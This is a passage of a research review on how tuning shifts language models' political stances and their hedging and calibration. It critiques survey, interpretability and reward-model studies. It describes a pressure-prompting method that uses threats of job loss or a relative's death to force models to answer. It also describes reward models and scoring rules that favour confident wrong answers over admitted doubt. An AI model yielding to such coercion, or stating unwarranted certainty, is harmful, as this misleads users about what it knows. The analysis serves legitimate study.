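Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift attributed to RLHF could also be an artifact of these biases, but their evidence for this is weaker. They left OpenAI's models out of the opinion-survey analysis because of the cost, so they didn't retest text-davinci-003, the model with the most striking result. Santurkar and colleagues had also found that their results held when they changed the order of the options.

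### A faint lean after thousands of answers

Ceron and colleagues repeated each question far more often. They started with 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are websites that match voters with parties. One statement was that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. The team combined these with 12 instructions to get 72 prompts per statement, then sampled 30 answers to each prompt.

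This produced 2,160 answers per statement. The reversed versions help expose a model that agrees with everything, because its answers will contradict each other. The team sorted the statements into eight policy issues and scored each model's stance on each issue from −1 to +1, where zero means the model agrees as often as it disagrees.

They also looked for the same stances in the models' training data. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset and used two language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. These ratios may be too low, because the labelling method recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones.

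Olmo 3 was the only model with published data for every stage the team examined. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the model's stances on the eight issues and those in the training data, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Olmo 3 version | Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Dolma 3 (main text collection) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
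| Base | Dolmino 3 (later, more filtered collection) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| After SFT | Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| After DPO | Preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, for example in favour of environmental protection and a larger welfare state. But its stances were weaker, and on two of the eight issues they were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

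The SFT data contained a smaller share of political documents than the base model's training text, but those documents were much more one-sided. They took a significantly stronger stance on welfare, foreign policy, the environment, civil rights and migration. The SFT model had the highest correlation with its training data.

The DPO data were less lopsided than the SFT data. Their stance was significantly stronger than that of the base models' training text on three issues: welfare, civil rights, and law and order. But the number of left-leaning documents is a poor guide to what a model learns from DPO, because a pair of answers that lean equally left does little to move the model further left.

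The stronger stances after SFT may reflect the one-sided examples, or just the model's new ability to answer the question. A model that stops giving random answers will appear to have stronger opinions even if its underlying lean stays the same.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

The correlation between the stances in a model's training data and the model's own stances averaged 0.88. Five of the seven correlations in this average come from Olmo 3, because the researchers also included its final version. Falcon 2, from another developer, had a correlation of 0.88 with its own training text. Pythia, a third base model, had a correlation of 0.66, which was not statistically significant. It gave many invalid answers and had no clear stance on four of the eight issues.

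Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per policy issue. Four issues are worded so that support is left-wing, such as expanded environmental protection, and four so that support is right-wing, such as restrictive migration policy. If a dataset and a model both lean left on all eight issues, both will have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the other four, so the correlation between them will always be positive and often high.

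Ceron and colleagues' published document counts show how strong this effect is. In Falcon 2's training text, the stances range from +0.59 on environmental protection to −0.49 on liberal economic policy. A hypothetical model that leaned left equally on every issue, scoring +0.1 on four issues and −0.1 on the other four, would have a correlation of 0.91 with that text, higher than Falcon 2's own. The reported correlations therefore show that the data and the models both lean left, but they are weak evidence that a model learned its view on each issue from the documents about that issue.

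The correlation also doesn't depend on how strong the model's stances are. The imaginary model's correlation would be 0.91 whether its stances had a strength of 0.1 or 0.9, so Olmo 3's base model can have weak stances that still correlate at 0.92 with its data.

The correlations also don't show what caused the lean. The stances in the four collections of base training text correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances will also resemble those in text it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal. Showing a cause would require changing the political content of the training text and retraining the model.

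### Giving the base model examples

More answers reduce random error, but they don't help if the base model doesn't understand what kind of reply a question calls for. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) addressed this by showing the model one legislator's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions, then having it predict that person's answer to a further question about values. They used the answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament. Without these examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens.

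When given the examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B could predict some answers well. On a question about redistribution, it correctly predicted the answers of 82% of the legislators, compared with 52% for always guessing the majority answer. The base model must therefore contain information about which political opinions go together. But its probabilities stayed close to an even split. Across all seven questions, it gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, while the tuned version averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 41 points.

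Haller and colleagues report that tuning sometimes reversed the direction of a model's bias, which they define as its average probability of "yes" minus the share of legislators who said yes. In their example, about 30% of legislators agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The base model gave "yes" an average probability of about 51%, and the tuned model about 3%. The bias changed from positive to negative, but tuning moved the model from near indifference to near certainty rather than reversing a strong view.

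The method doesn't work for every model. The base version of OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, answered "no" in all 1,222 cases despite the 60 examples. The task measures how well a model predicts other people's answers, and those predictions may differ from the opinions it gives when nobody tells it whom to imitate.

These experiments suggest that a base model contains a lot of information about political opinion but leans only weakly to one side. A weak lean mixed with noise would produce both Rozado's scores near the centre and the even splits in the shuffled surveys. Ceron and colleagues had a better chance of detecting a lean, because 2,160 independent answers to a single statement would have a random error of only about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. Their result is the best evidence of a lean before tuning, but it depends mainly on Olmo 3 and Falcon 2.

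### Stances that appear under forced choice

Requiring tuned models to pick an option can also distort their results. Röttger and colleagues put increasing pressure on models to answer the Political Compass questions. In the mildest version, they told the model to answer only with the label of an option. In later versions, they said that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose, and then that the user's grandmother would die as well.

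One version of GPT-3.5 picked an option for just 1 of the 62 propositions when it was free not to. After the threat about the user's job, it picked one for 61. Without the instruction, a researcher would have almost no answers from which to calculate a political profile. The GPT-4 versions hardly ever complied, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when threats were added. A model's apparent politics can therefore depend on how it responds to pressure.

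Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to express an opinion in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most of the free-text versions. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. On economic questions, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were from a left-wing answer to a right-wing one.

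These changes may not be purely political. Both models tended to disagree with propositions in free text, whatever the subject, so the direction of the shift depends partly on how the propositions are worded. The free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so they don't show what the models would have written if they could have stayed neutral.

Rozado disputes the comparison of models' political test results to a "spinning arrow" in the title of Röttger and colleagues' paper. In Rozado's tests, scores typically varied by only about 8% between attempts and leaned the same way across models and tests. This is compatible with Röttger and colleagues' results. Both of the models they tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten rewordings of the question, but rewording could move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.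 The direction of a tuned model's lean is therefore much more reliable than the size of the lean.

Comparisons of models before and after tuning rely on changes in test scores, which this instability affects. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on political text and on politically neutral text. The paper calls the starting models "base", although their developers had already tuned them. Neutral text changed the scores about as often as political text did. For Llama 3, the score on the social axis changed significantly in all four tasks with neutral text and in three of the four with political text. Developers could therefore change a model's political test score by training it to summarise or answer questions, without any political examples.

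## Llama models completing political sentences before and after tuning

Forced-choice tests find a left lean in tuned models, but they don't allow a balanced answer. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam instead gave models the opening of a sentence and let them continue it freely. The 84 openings covered disputed policies, historical events, scientific topics and everyday matters such as cooking. Tam tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the tuned version, called Instruct.

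### From advocacy to description

The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", then added a complaint that most counties have no abortion provider. The tuned model wrote that abortion access is "a complex and sensitive topic" and that it would give a neutral summary, then began listing the arguments.

The base model didn't always take the same political side. It defended diversity programmes in the federal government, but wrote that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. When an opening named the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the base model continued in that organisation's voice.

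Openings like these are likely to come from opinion articles or an organisation's website, so the partisan voice may be typical of those sources. A researcher would need many completions of the same opening to find out whether the base model leans one way on abortion.

The tuned model often started a new sentence instead of finishing the one it was given, as an assistant would when replying to a message. It described Medicare for All as a proposed reform, and it turned the opening about Donald Trump's presidency into a list of key events.

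Tam describes the tuned model's output as neutral and multi-perspective on all 84 openings, but supports this with examples rather than a count. The abortion answer is two-sided, while the answers about Medicare for All, Trump and diversity programmes begin as plain description. None of them is a refusal. Without a count of each type, readers can't compare this result with the neutral or refusal rates in other studies.

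### How the partisan score works

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) measured what happened inside the two models. As Llama 3.1 8B processes a text, each of its 32 layers represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Tam searched the tuned model's activations for a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic language, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023.

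For each tweet, Tam recorded the activations at the last token and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the author's party from them. The classifier learns one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. Together the weights define a direction, ω, and the partisan score of any text is

s = h · ω

where h is the list of activations. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Positive scores are on the Republican side and negative scores on the Democratic side.

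Classifiers trained on the first few layers did little better than chance, but the signal was strong and stable from layer 14 onwards. The score from layer 18, which Tam used, ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the gap suggests that the activations contain more partisan information than the model's answers do.

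A single score also leaves out some of that information. When Tam replaced the trained weights with the difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations, the 93.5% fell to about 71.5%. Tam takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship along more than one dimension.

### A narrower range of scores

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam calculated the score of each of the 84 openings in both models. The table also gives the scores of the tweets, which come from the tuned model.

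| | Lowest | Highest | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 84 openings | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Tuned model, 84 openings | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.070 |
| Democrats' tweets | – | – | – | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republicans' tweets | – | – | – | 0.080 | 0.097 |

After tuning, the range of scores shrank by a factor of more than four and the standard deviation by a factor of more than three. The range depends heavily on one opening, the sentence about the Heritage Foundation, which had the base model's highest score. Without that sentence, the base model's standard deviation would fall to about 0.20, still almost three times the tuned model's, so the narrowing doesn't depend on one extreme case.

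Tam learned the direction from the tuned model only, and warns that the base model's scores shouldn't be read as partisan, because tuning changes which patterns are active at layer 18. In the base model, the Heritage Foundation opening scores about twelve standard deviations above the average tweet by a Republican politician. That gap is too large to be a difference in partisanship, so the score probably reflects something else.

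A direction from one version of a model does not always work in the other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in base and tuned models, but the direction for refusal differed, and the base model's version worked poorly in the tuned model. Training a second classifier on the base model's activations would show whether partisanship is more like truthfulness or refusal.

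The prompt format may also have affected the scores. If the tuned model received the openings as chat messages, every prompt would have ended with the same formatting tokens. Measuring the scores at those tokens could make them more similar even if tuning had no effect on the model's politics.

The tuned model's scores are also hard to interpret as politics. Their average, 0.169, is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, although the model's text was neutral. Tam investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. About two-thirds of the 0.169 (0.114) was the same for every opening.

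Tam attributes the constant to the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan scale. That explanation doesn't fit the other published figures, because the average over all tweets must lie between the two parties' averages of −0.086 and 0.080. Unless the two calculations use different zero points, most of the constant remains unexplained. The tuned model's scores are therefore better evidence that its activations became more similar across openings than that they moved to the political centre.

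### Neutral text from a model that recognises partisanship

Tam's main conclusion is that tuning disconnects partisan structure from the model's output without deleting it. Tam calls the resulting neutrality functional but not structural, because the model writes neutral text but keeps the patterns that could produce partisan text.

The classifier is the best evidence that the structure survives tuning. Tam found the partisan direction in the tuned model, so tuning can't have removed the information that separates the two parties' language.

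The evidence for the disconnection comes partly from the dictionary of features. Tam identified five features with clear political content, including progressive advocacy and attacks on Joe Biden. None of the five was active in the tuned model on any of the 84 openings, but they were rarely active in the base model either. In the base model, the Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation sentence, and another, which Tam links to social justice, was active on six openings, including ones about a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

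The tuned model also used fewer features across all the openings, 244 compared with 706 for the base model. But Tam built the dictionary from the tuned model's activations, so some of the base model's extra features may only reflect the dictionary's poor fit to that model.

When Tam artificially pushed the activations towards political features, the base model's text became partisan while the tuned model's stayed balanced. However, *The Amplifying Mirror* had produced partisan text from the tuned model by pushing along the whole partisan direction. Tam's description of the link as "severed" is therefore too strong. The tuned model can still write partisan text from its internal partisan patterns, though it is harder to make it do so.

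The direction separates texts by Republicans from texts by Democrats. This also doesn't show that the tuned model has a hidden political opinion, because a model needs that ability to summarise both sides of the abortion debate fairly. A political reporter can recognise a party's talking points without agreeing with them. The experiment found knowledge about partisans, although the word "mask" in the paper's title suggests that the model is partisan itself.

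Tam expects the neutrality to be fragile. If a conversation contains enough clues about a user's politics, the model's activations may drift in that direction until its answers lean the same way. The prediction is plausible, but the 84 openings can't test it because they contain no information about a user.

### Balance on the subject of steak

One of the openings was about the best way to cook a steak. The base model's completion recommended searing it and finishing it in the oven. The tuned model's completion first called it a matter of personal preference, then listed popular methods, starting with grilling.

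Tam treats this opening, about steak, as a control. The two models' answers contain similar practical advice and have almost the same partisan score, but tuning changed the form of the advice in much the same way as it changed the abortion answer. A single recommendation became a remark that people differ, followed by a list of options. Steak isn't a political topic, so at least some of the two-sided style on political questions may be a general way of answering.

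The feature analysis gave a similar result. On 83 of the 84 openings, the feature that contributed most to the tuned model's partisan score was one that Tam associates with formal, structured writing. The tweets that activated it most strongly had numbered points, cited sources and statistics, and covered subjects from border security to civil rights. Eighteen of the 20 that Tam classified by party were by Republicans, which would explain why a writing style adds to a Republican score. The one exception was the steak opening, so this feature doesn't account for the steak answer.

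A better test would use many more everyday questions, some with a widely accepted answer and some that are matters of taste. If the tuned model hedged on taste as often as on politics, a general habit of hedging would explain most of its political balance. If it hedged much more on politics, its training must have made it treat political subjects differently.

### What Meta did to Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 was not trained with RLHF in the strict sense, although the subtitle of *The Neutral Mask* attributes the change to RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes six rounds of SFT and DPO. The team also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, but found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card nevertheless lists the methods as SFT and RLHF, which may be one source of the confusion. Tam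 acknowledges that a model tuned with DPO may behave differently from one tuned with PPO.

Human preferences had already shaped Llama 3.1 before DPO began. In each round, the team had people compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on their choices. The team then used rejection sampling, in which an existing version of the model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and the answer the reward model scored highest was added to the SFT data. If the reward model gave balanced answers higher scores, SFT alone would have taught Llama to write them. Even a copy of Llama 3.1 saved between SFT and DPO therefore wouldn't separate the effects of imitation from those of human preference, and Meta published only the base and finished versions.

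DPO could then have strengthened the habit. The Llama Team set β to 0.1, which is low enough in theory to turn a modest preference into a near-universal habit. It also discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the answers, so a very slight preference for balance might never have reached the training data.

Some of the style may come from Meta's decisions. In later rounds, the team added instructions about tone, style and formatting when it generated answers for rejection sampling. It limited the share of examples with overused apologies, and collected a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory claims are common. Meta says it also rewrote the answers in its safety data to follow guidelines on tone. The paper mainly describes the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, so details may differ for the 8B version.

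Tam's comparison measures the combined effect of all these steps, so it can't show which of them produced the balanced style.

### An earlier Llama model that did have RLHF

A short comparison uses Llama 2 70B, which Meta tuned with RLHF in the strict sense as well as SFT. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked the base and tuned versions to place the Democratic and Republican parties on numbered scales. The questions came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and covered ten topics such as health insurance and defence spending. On most of the scales, 1 was the most liberal position and 7 the most conservative.

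The two versions gave the same average placement in 8 of the 20 cases. Jeoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier research in which tuning mostly changed a model's style. But the average placement changed in the other 12 cases, and in 10 of those the tuned model's published average was more conservative.

Jeoung and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make a model exaggerate the parties' positions, mainly because the base model often placed Republicans less far to the right than the tuned model did. Their figures support this only weakly. In four of the five cases where the Democrats' placement changed, the tuned model made them look more moderate. The base model also made some large mistakes. On government aid to Black Americans, it put both parties at 1, the position most in favour of aid, whereas Republican voters placed themselves at 5.1 on average. The tuned model put the Republicans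 at 4, closer to those voters' average.

These questions test where a model places the two parties, not how it writes about political issues. The tuned Llama 2 could have placed them as its base model did and still written far more balanced prose about abortion. The 40% match is therefore compatible with Tam's finding that the tuned Llama 3.1 can identify partisan language but seldom writes it. The match doesn't show how much RLHF contributes to hedging, which the test couldn't record.

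## Words of uncertainty on factual questions before and after RLHF

In Tam's experiment, the tuned Llama 3.1 gave balanced summaries where the base model had taken a side. On questions with a correct answer, however, RLHF seems to have made models sound more certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found this in models from 2023 and earlier, and looked for the cause in reward models and human raters' preferences. In studies from 2025 and 2026, reward models still penalised words of doubt, but the effect on current assistants is less clear.

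### Asking models how sure they are

Zhou and colleagues took 284 questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects from law to computer security. They put each question to nine tuned models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 prompts. One prompt was the question alone. In another 24, they asked the model to express its certainty, for example "Please answer the question and provide your certainty level". In eight they asked it to explain its reasoning, and in 16 they asked for both.

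The team read the answers, wrote search patterns for phrases about certainty, and checked 100 random matches by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 105 markers of uncertainty, which the paper calls weakeners, and 76 markers of certainty, which it calls strengtheners, such as "I am confident" and "undoubtedly".

When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers included a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty. Prompts that asked for a level of certainty raised this to 65%. Across all prompts except those with only the question, 20% of answers contained a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty) and 14% an uncertainty marker. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with an uncertainty marker and 25% for guessing. The phrases therefore gave some indication of accuracy,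 but nearly half of the answers with a strengthener were wrong.

To find where the confidence came from, the team gave the same prompts to davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the base, supervised and RLHF models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base and supervised models used more uncertainty markers than strengtheners, while the RLHF models used more strengtheners.

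The GPT-3 comparison is more useful because the reversal appears between the supervised model and the RLHF model, although the two are not a matched pair. The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF because Meta's chat models had gone through both. The smallest Llama 2 chat model was an exception in the main experiment, where it used more uncertainty markers than strengtheners.

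These results describe the balance between uncertainty markers and strengtheners, not the total amount of hedging. A tuned model that follows the instruction more reliably could use more uncertainty markers than its base model and still use even more strengtheners.

### From the raters to the reward model

Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions like "What is the capital of X?" paired with replies that used 30 common phrasings, such as "I think it's". They also searched four public preference datasets for similar phrases. The table shows these results alongside those of an experiment in which 25 people read the start of an AI system's reply to a hard question about a capital city and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

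| | People relied on the reply | Average reward score | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 | – | – |
| Strengthener | 89% | 0.82 | 2.95% | 2.72% |
| Uncertainty marker | 10% | −1.86 | 5.02% | 4.47% |

People trusted plain statements almost as much as emphatic ones, so a model that drops its uncertainty markers will sound confident even if it never writes "I'm certain". The reward model, however, scored plain statements far above emphatic ones, and it seems to have penalised any comment on certainty, especially expressions of doubt.

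The gap in the preference data is much smaller, at about half a percentage point. Uncertainty markers appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. If the datasets contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters chose about 47% of the texts with an uncertainty marker and 48% of those with a strengthener, where 50% would mean no preference. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts with uncertainty markers 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones.

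Training can amplify even a small preference. With β at 0.1, a 53% preference for plain answers would lead the optimal model to give plain answers about 77% of the time, if the starting model gave plain and hedged answers equally often.

The reward scores imply a much stronger preference for plain replies than raters showed in the datasets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.88 between plain and doubtful replies means that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. The difference may come from the questions. A question about a capital city has one correct answer that is easy to look up, so "I'm not sure" is an obvious weakness in a reply. The datasets contain summaries, longer answers and conversations, where a word of caution may be accurate and useful.

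The datasets also don't control for content. People often write "I'm not sure" when they know little, and models trained on their text may do the same, so raters may have rejected some answers that express uncertainty because they were wrong or unhelpful. Separating the effect of the words from that of the content requires comparing two answers that differ only in their words of uncertainty.

### Reward models in 2026

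Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning and wrote each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible replies from best to worst as follows: correct and direct, correct but unsure, wrong but unsure, wrong and direct.

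None of the five reward models they tested did this consistently. Each model ranked the correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer began with the expression of doubt. The drop was 9.4 percentage points for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for four newer models. The older model was often close to chance at recognising correct answers, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its smaller drop does not necessarily mean it was more tolerant of doubt.

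One of the newer models, a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, led a public ranking of reward models at the time of the tests. It scored a wrong answer stated directly higher than a correct answer stated with doubt 54% of the time on MMLU questions and 73% of the time on grade-school mathematics. It also scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version in nearly every case, including on questions where it had failed to pick out the correct answer.

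There was at least one exception to the penalty for doubt. On a set of trivia questions with plausible wrong options, the Allen Institute's reward model scored the doubtful version of a wrong answer above the confident one 63% of the time. The penalty therefore depends on the reward model and the subject, though all five models showed it on average.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the reward models' bias against doubt. They found the direction in each model's activations that separates doubtful from direct answers, and subtracted it before calculating the score. The drop in accuracy then fell to less than 2 points for every model, and average performance on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. A reward model evidently doesn't need the bias to recognise good answers. The team didn't train an assistant with either the original or the altered reward models, so the experiment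 doesn't show how much of the bias an assistant would pick up.

Some developers deliberately penalise uncertainty markers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts words such as "perhaps", "might be" and "appears" in each caption. Each marker beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra markers cut it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from getting higher scores from the judge by hedging everything. The developers expected reinforcement learning to increase hedging in this setting unless they intervened.

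Scoring rules can discourage models from expressing uncertainty even without human preferences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training and evaluation methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, while saying "I don't know" scores nothing. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would create the same incentive if the reward used that rule. A decline in uncertainty markers in a recent model may therefore have little to do with its raters.

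### Confidence in the probabilities

A model can also be overconfident in its probabilities, whatever words it uses. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

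where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If every answer has 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, the error is 0.20.

In the best-known comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after post-training. The model nevertheless became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before RLHF but much better afterward.

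GPT-4's base and tuned versions presumably also received different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the change came from training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of training and prompting in newer models. They gave MMLU questions to six base models, then to the tuned versions with the same plain prompt, and finally to the tuned versions in the usual chat format.

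| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
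| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Training raised calibration error by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the tuned models again did worse. But the base models also did poorly, with errors of 0.27 to 0.41. Base models' probabilities are well calibrated, but their more frequent use of "I'm not sure" doesn't mean they use it when they are likely to be wrong.

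*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why base models are calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% right, it could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence. Training on text prediction tends to remove such easily corrected errors. Preference training has no similar tendency, because it rewards answers that score well whether or not their probabilities match the facts. The team found that reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration of base models, and that step-by-step reasoning also broke it, even without tuning.

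Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also damage calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 2 after each stage of post-training and found that every method examined damaged calibration on trivia questions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) had a better result for SFT. It trained an already tuned Qwen3 model further in three ways on identical data. The calibration error was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, with a similar pattern for DPO. The model's error had been slightly above 0.135 before this training, so the experiment is stronger evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning destroys it. Another comparison of training methods, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), also found the worst calibration after DPO.

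The reliability of a model's confidence also depends on when it is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning had unreliable confidence before it began to reason, but its confidence in a finished chain of reasoning was the most useful for picking out correct answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning are the most likely causes of overconfidence, but the Olmo 2 results show that they don't account for all of it.

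### Questions that nobody can answer

The main evidence against a general loss of hedging comes from Llama 2, one of the model families in which Zhou and colleagues found more strengtheners after RLHF. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in free-text answers, without asking the models to comment on their certainty. Some questions were unanswerable, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred.

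The RLHF model used an average of 4.79 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.67 on answerable ones. It also used a wider variety of hedge words than the base model. But most of the gap between the two kinds of question existed before RLHF. The base model used 4.41 hedge words on unanswerable questions, so RLHF added only 0.38, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 4.45 for the RLHF model's answers. The counts are not adjusted for length, and longer answers have more room for hedge words.

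RLHF made the hedging slightly more informative. For a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the chance that the unanswerable one got more hedge words (counting ties as half) rose from 69% to 75%. The same count was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaging 53%, where 50% is chance. The tuned Llama 2 hedged much less on answerable questions it got wrong than on questions that had no answer.

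After RLHF, the model's probabilities still contained some of the information about uncertainty that its wording left out. RLHF made the answers more confident and less varied, but on trivia questions, the variation between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than before. This kind of overconfidence raises the model's confidence in all its answers but doesn't necessarily disrupt their ranking by how likely they are to be correct.

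Newer assistants still use uncertainty markers inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted it, then averaged the confidence for each marker. This method doesn't penalize a model for using "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it does so consistently.

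GPT-5's average confidence when using a marker on one dataset predicted its confidence when using the same marker on new questions from that dataset, with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets the error was 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence also varied little from marker to marker. A reader therefore can't learn what "it is likely" means in one subject and rely on it in another. The study didn't test base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning caused the problem.

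Current reward models still penalise expressed doubt, and tuned models are still overconfident in their probabilities. Neither finding shows that today's assistants use fewer uncertainty markers than their base models, because none of these 2026 studies repeated Zhou and colleagues' count.

### How RLHF can both increase and reduce hedging

Two-sided answers don't need uncertainty markers, so a model can give more of these answers while using fewer words like "probably". Suppose tuning changes a model's answer about the capital of Mauritania from "I think it's Nouakchott" to "Nouakchott", and its answer about immigration from "We should probably admit more people" to a plain summary of both sides. A researcher would find that tuning reduced hedging if they counted uncertainty markers, but increased it if they counted neutral answers.

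The same reward could produce both changes. A reward model that gives a low score to "I'm not entirely sure" need not give a low score to a confident summary of two positions, and a rater who wants a direct answer about a capital city may still dislike an assistant that takes sides on immigration. This is only a possible explanation, because the fall in uncertainty markers relative to strengtheners comes from GPT-3 and Llama 2 models trained with RLHF, while Tam's balanced political prose comes from a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO. Counting uncertainty markers and two-sided answers in the published copies of Olmo 3, on both factual and political questions, would show whether the two changes happen at the same stage of training.

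## What reward models prefer: political lean, vagueness and half-truths

A reward model that scores one side's political opinions higher could push a tuned model towards that side, and one that scores vague answers higher could make it evasive. Researchers have found both tendencies in public reward models. Whether these tendencies explain what tuned models write about politics is much less certain, because most of the studies either test only the reward model or use non-political questions.

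### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

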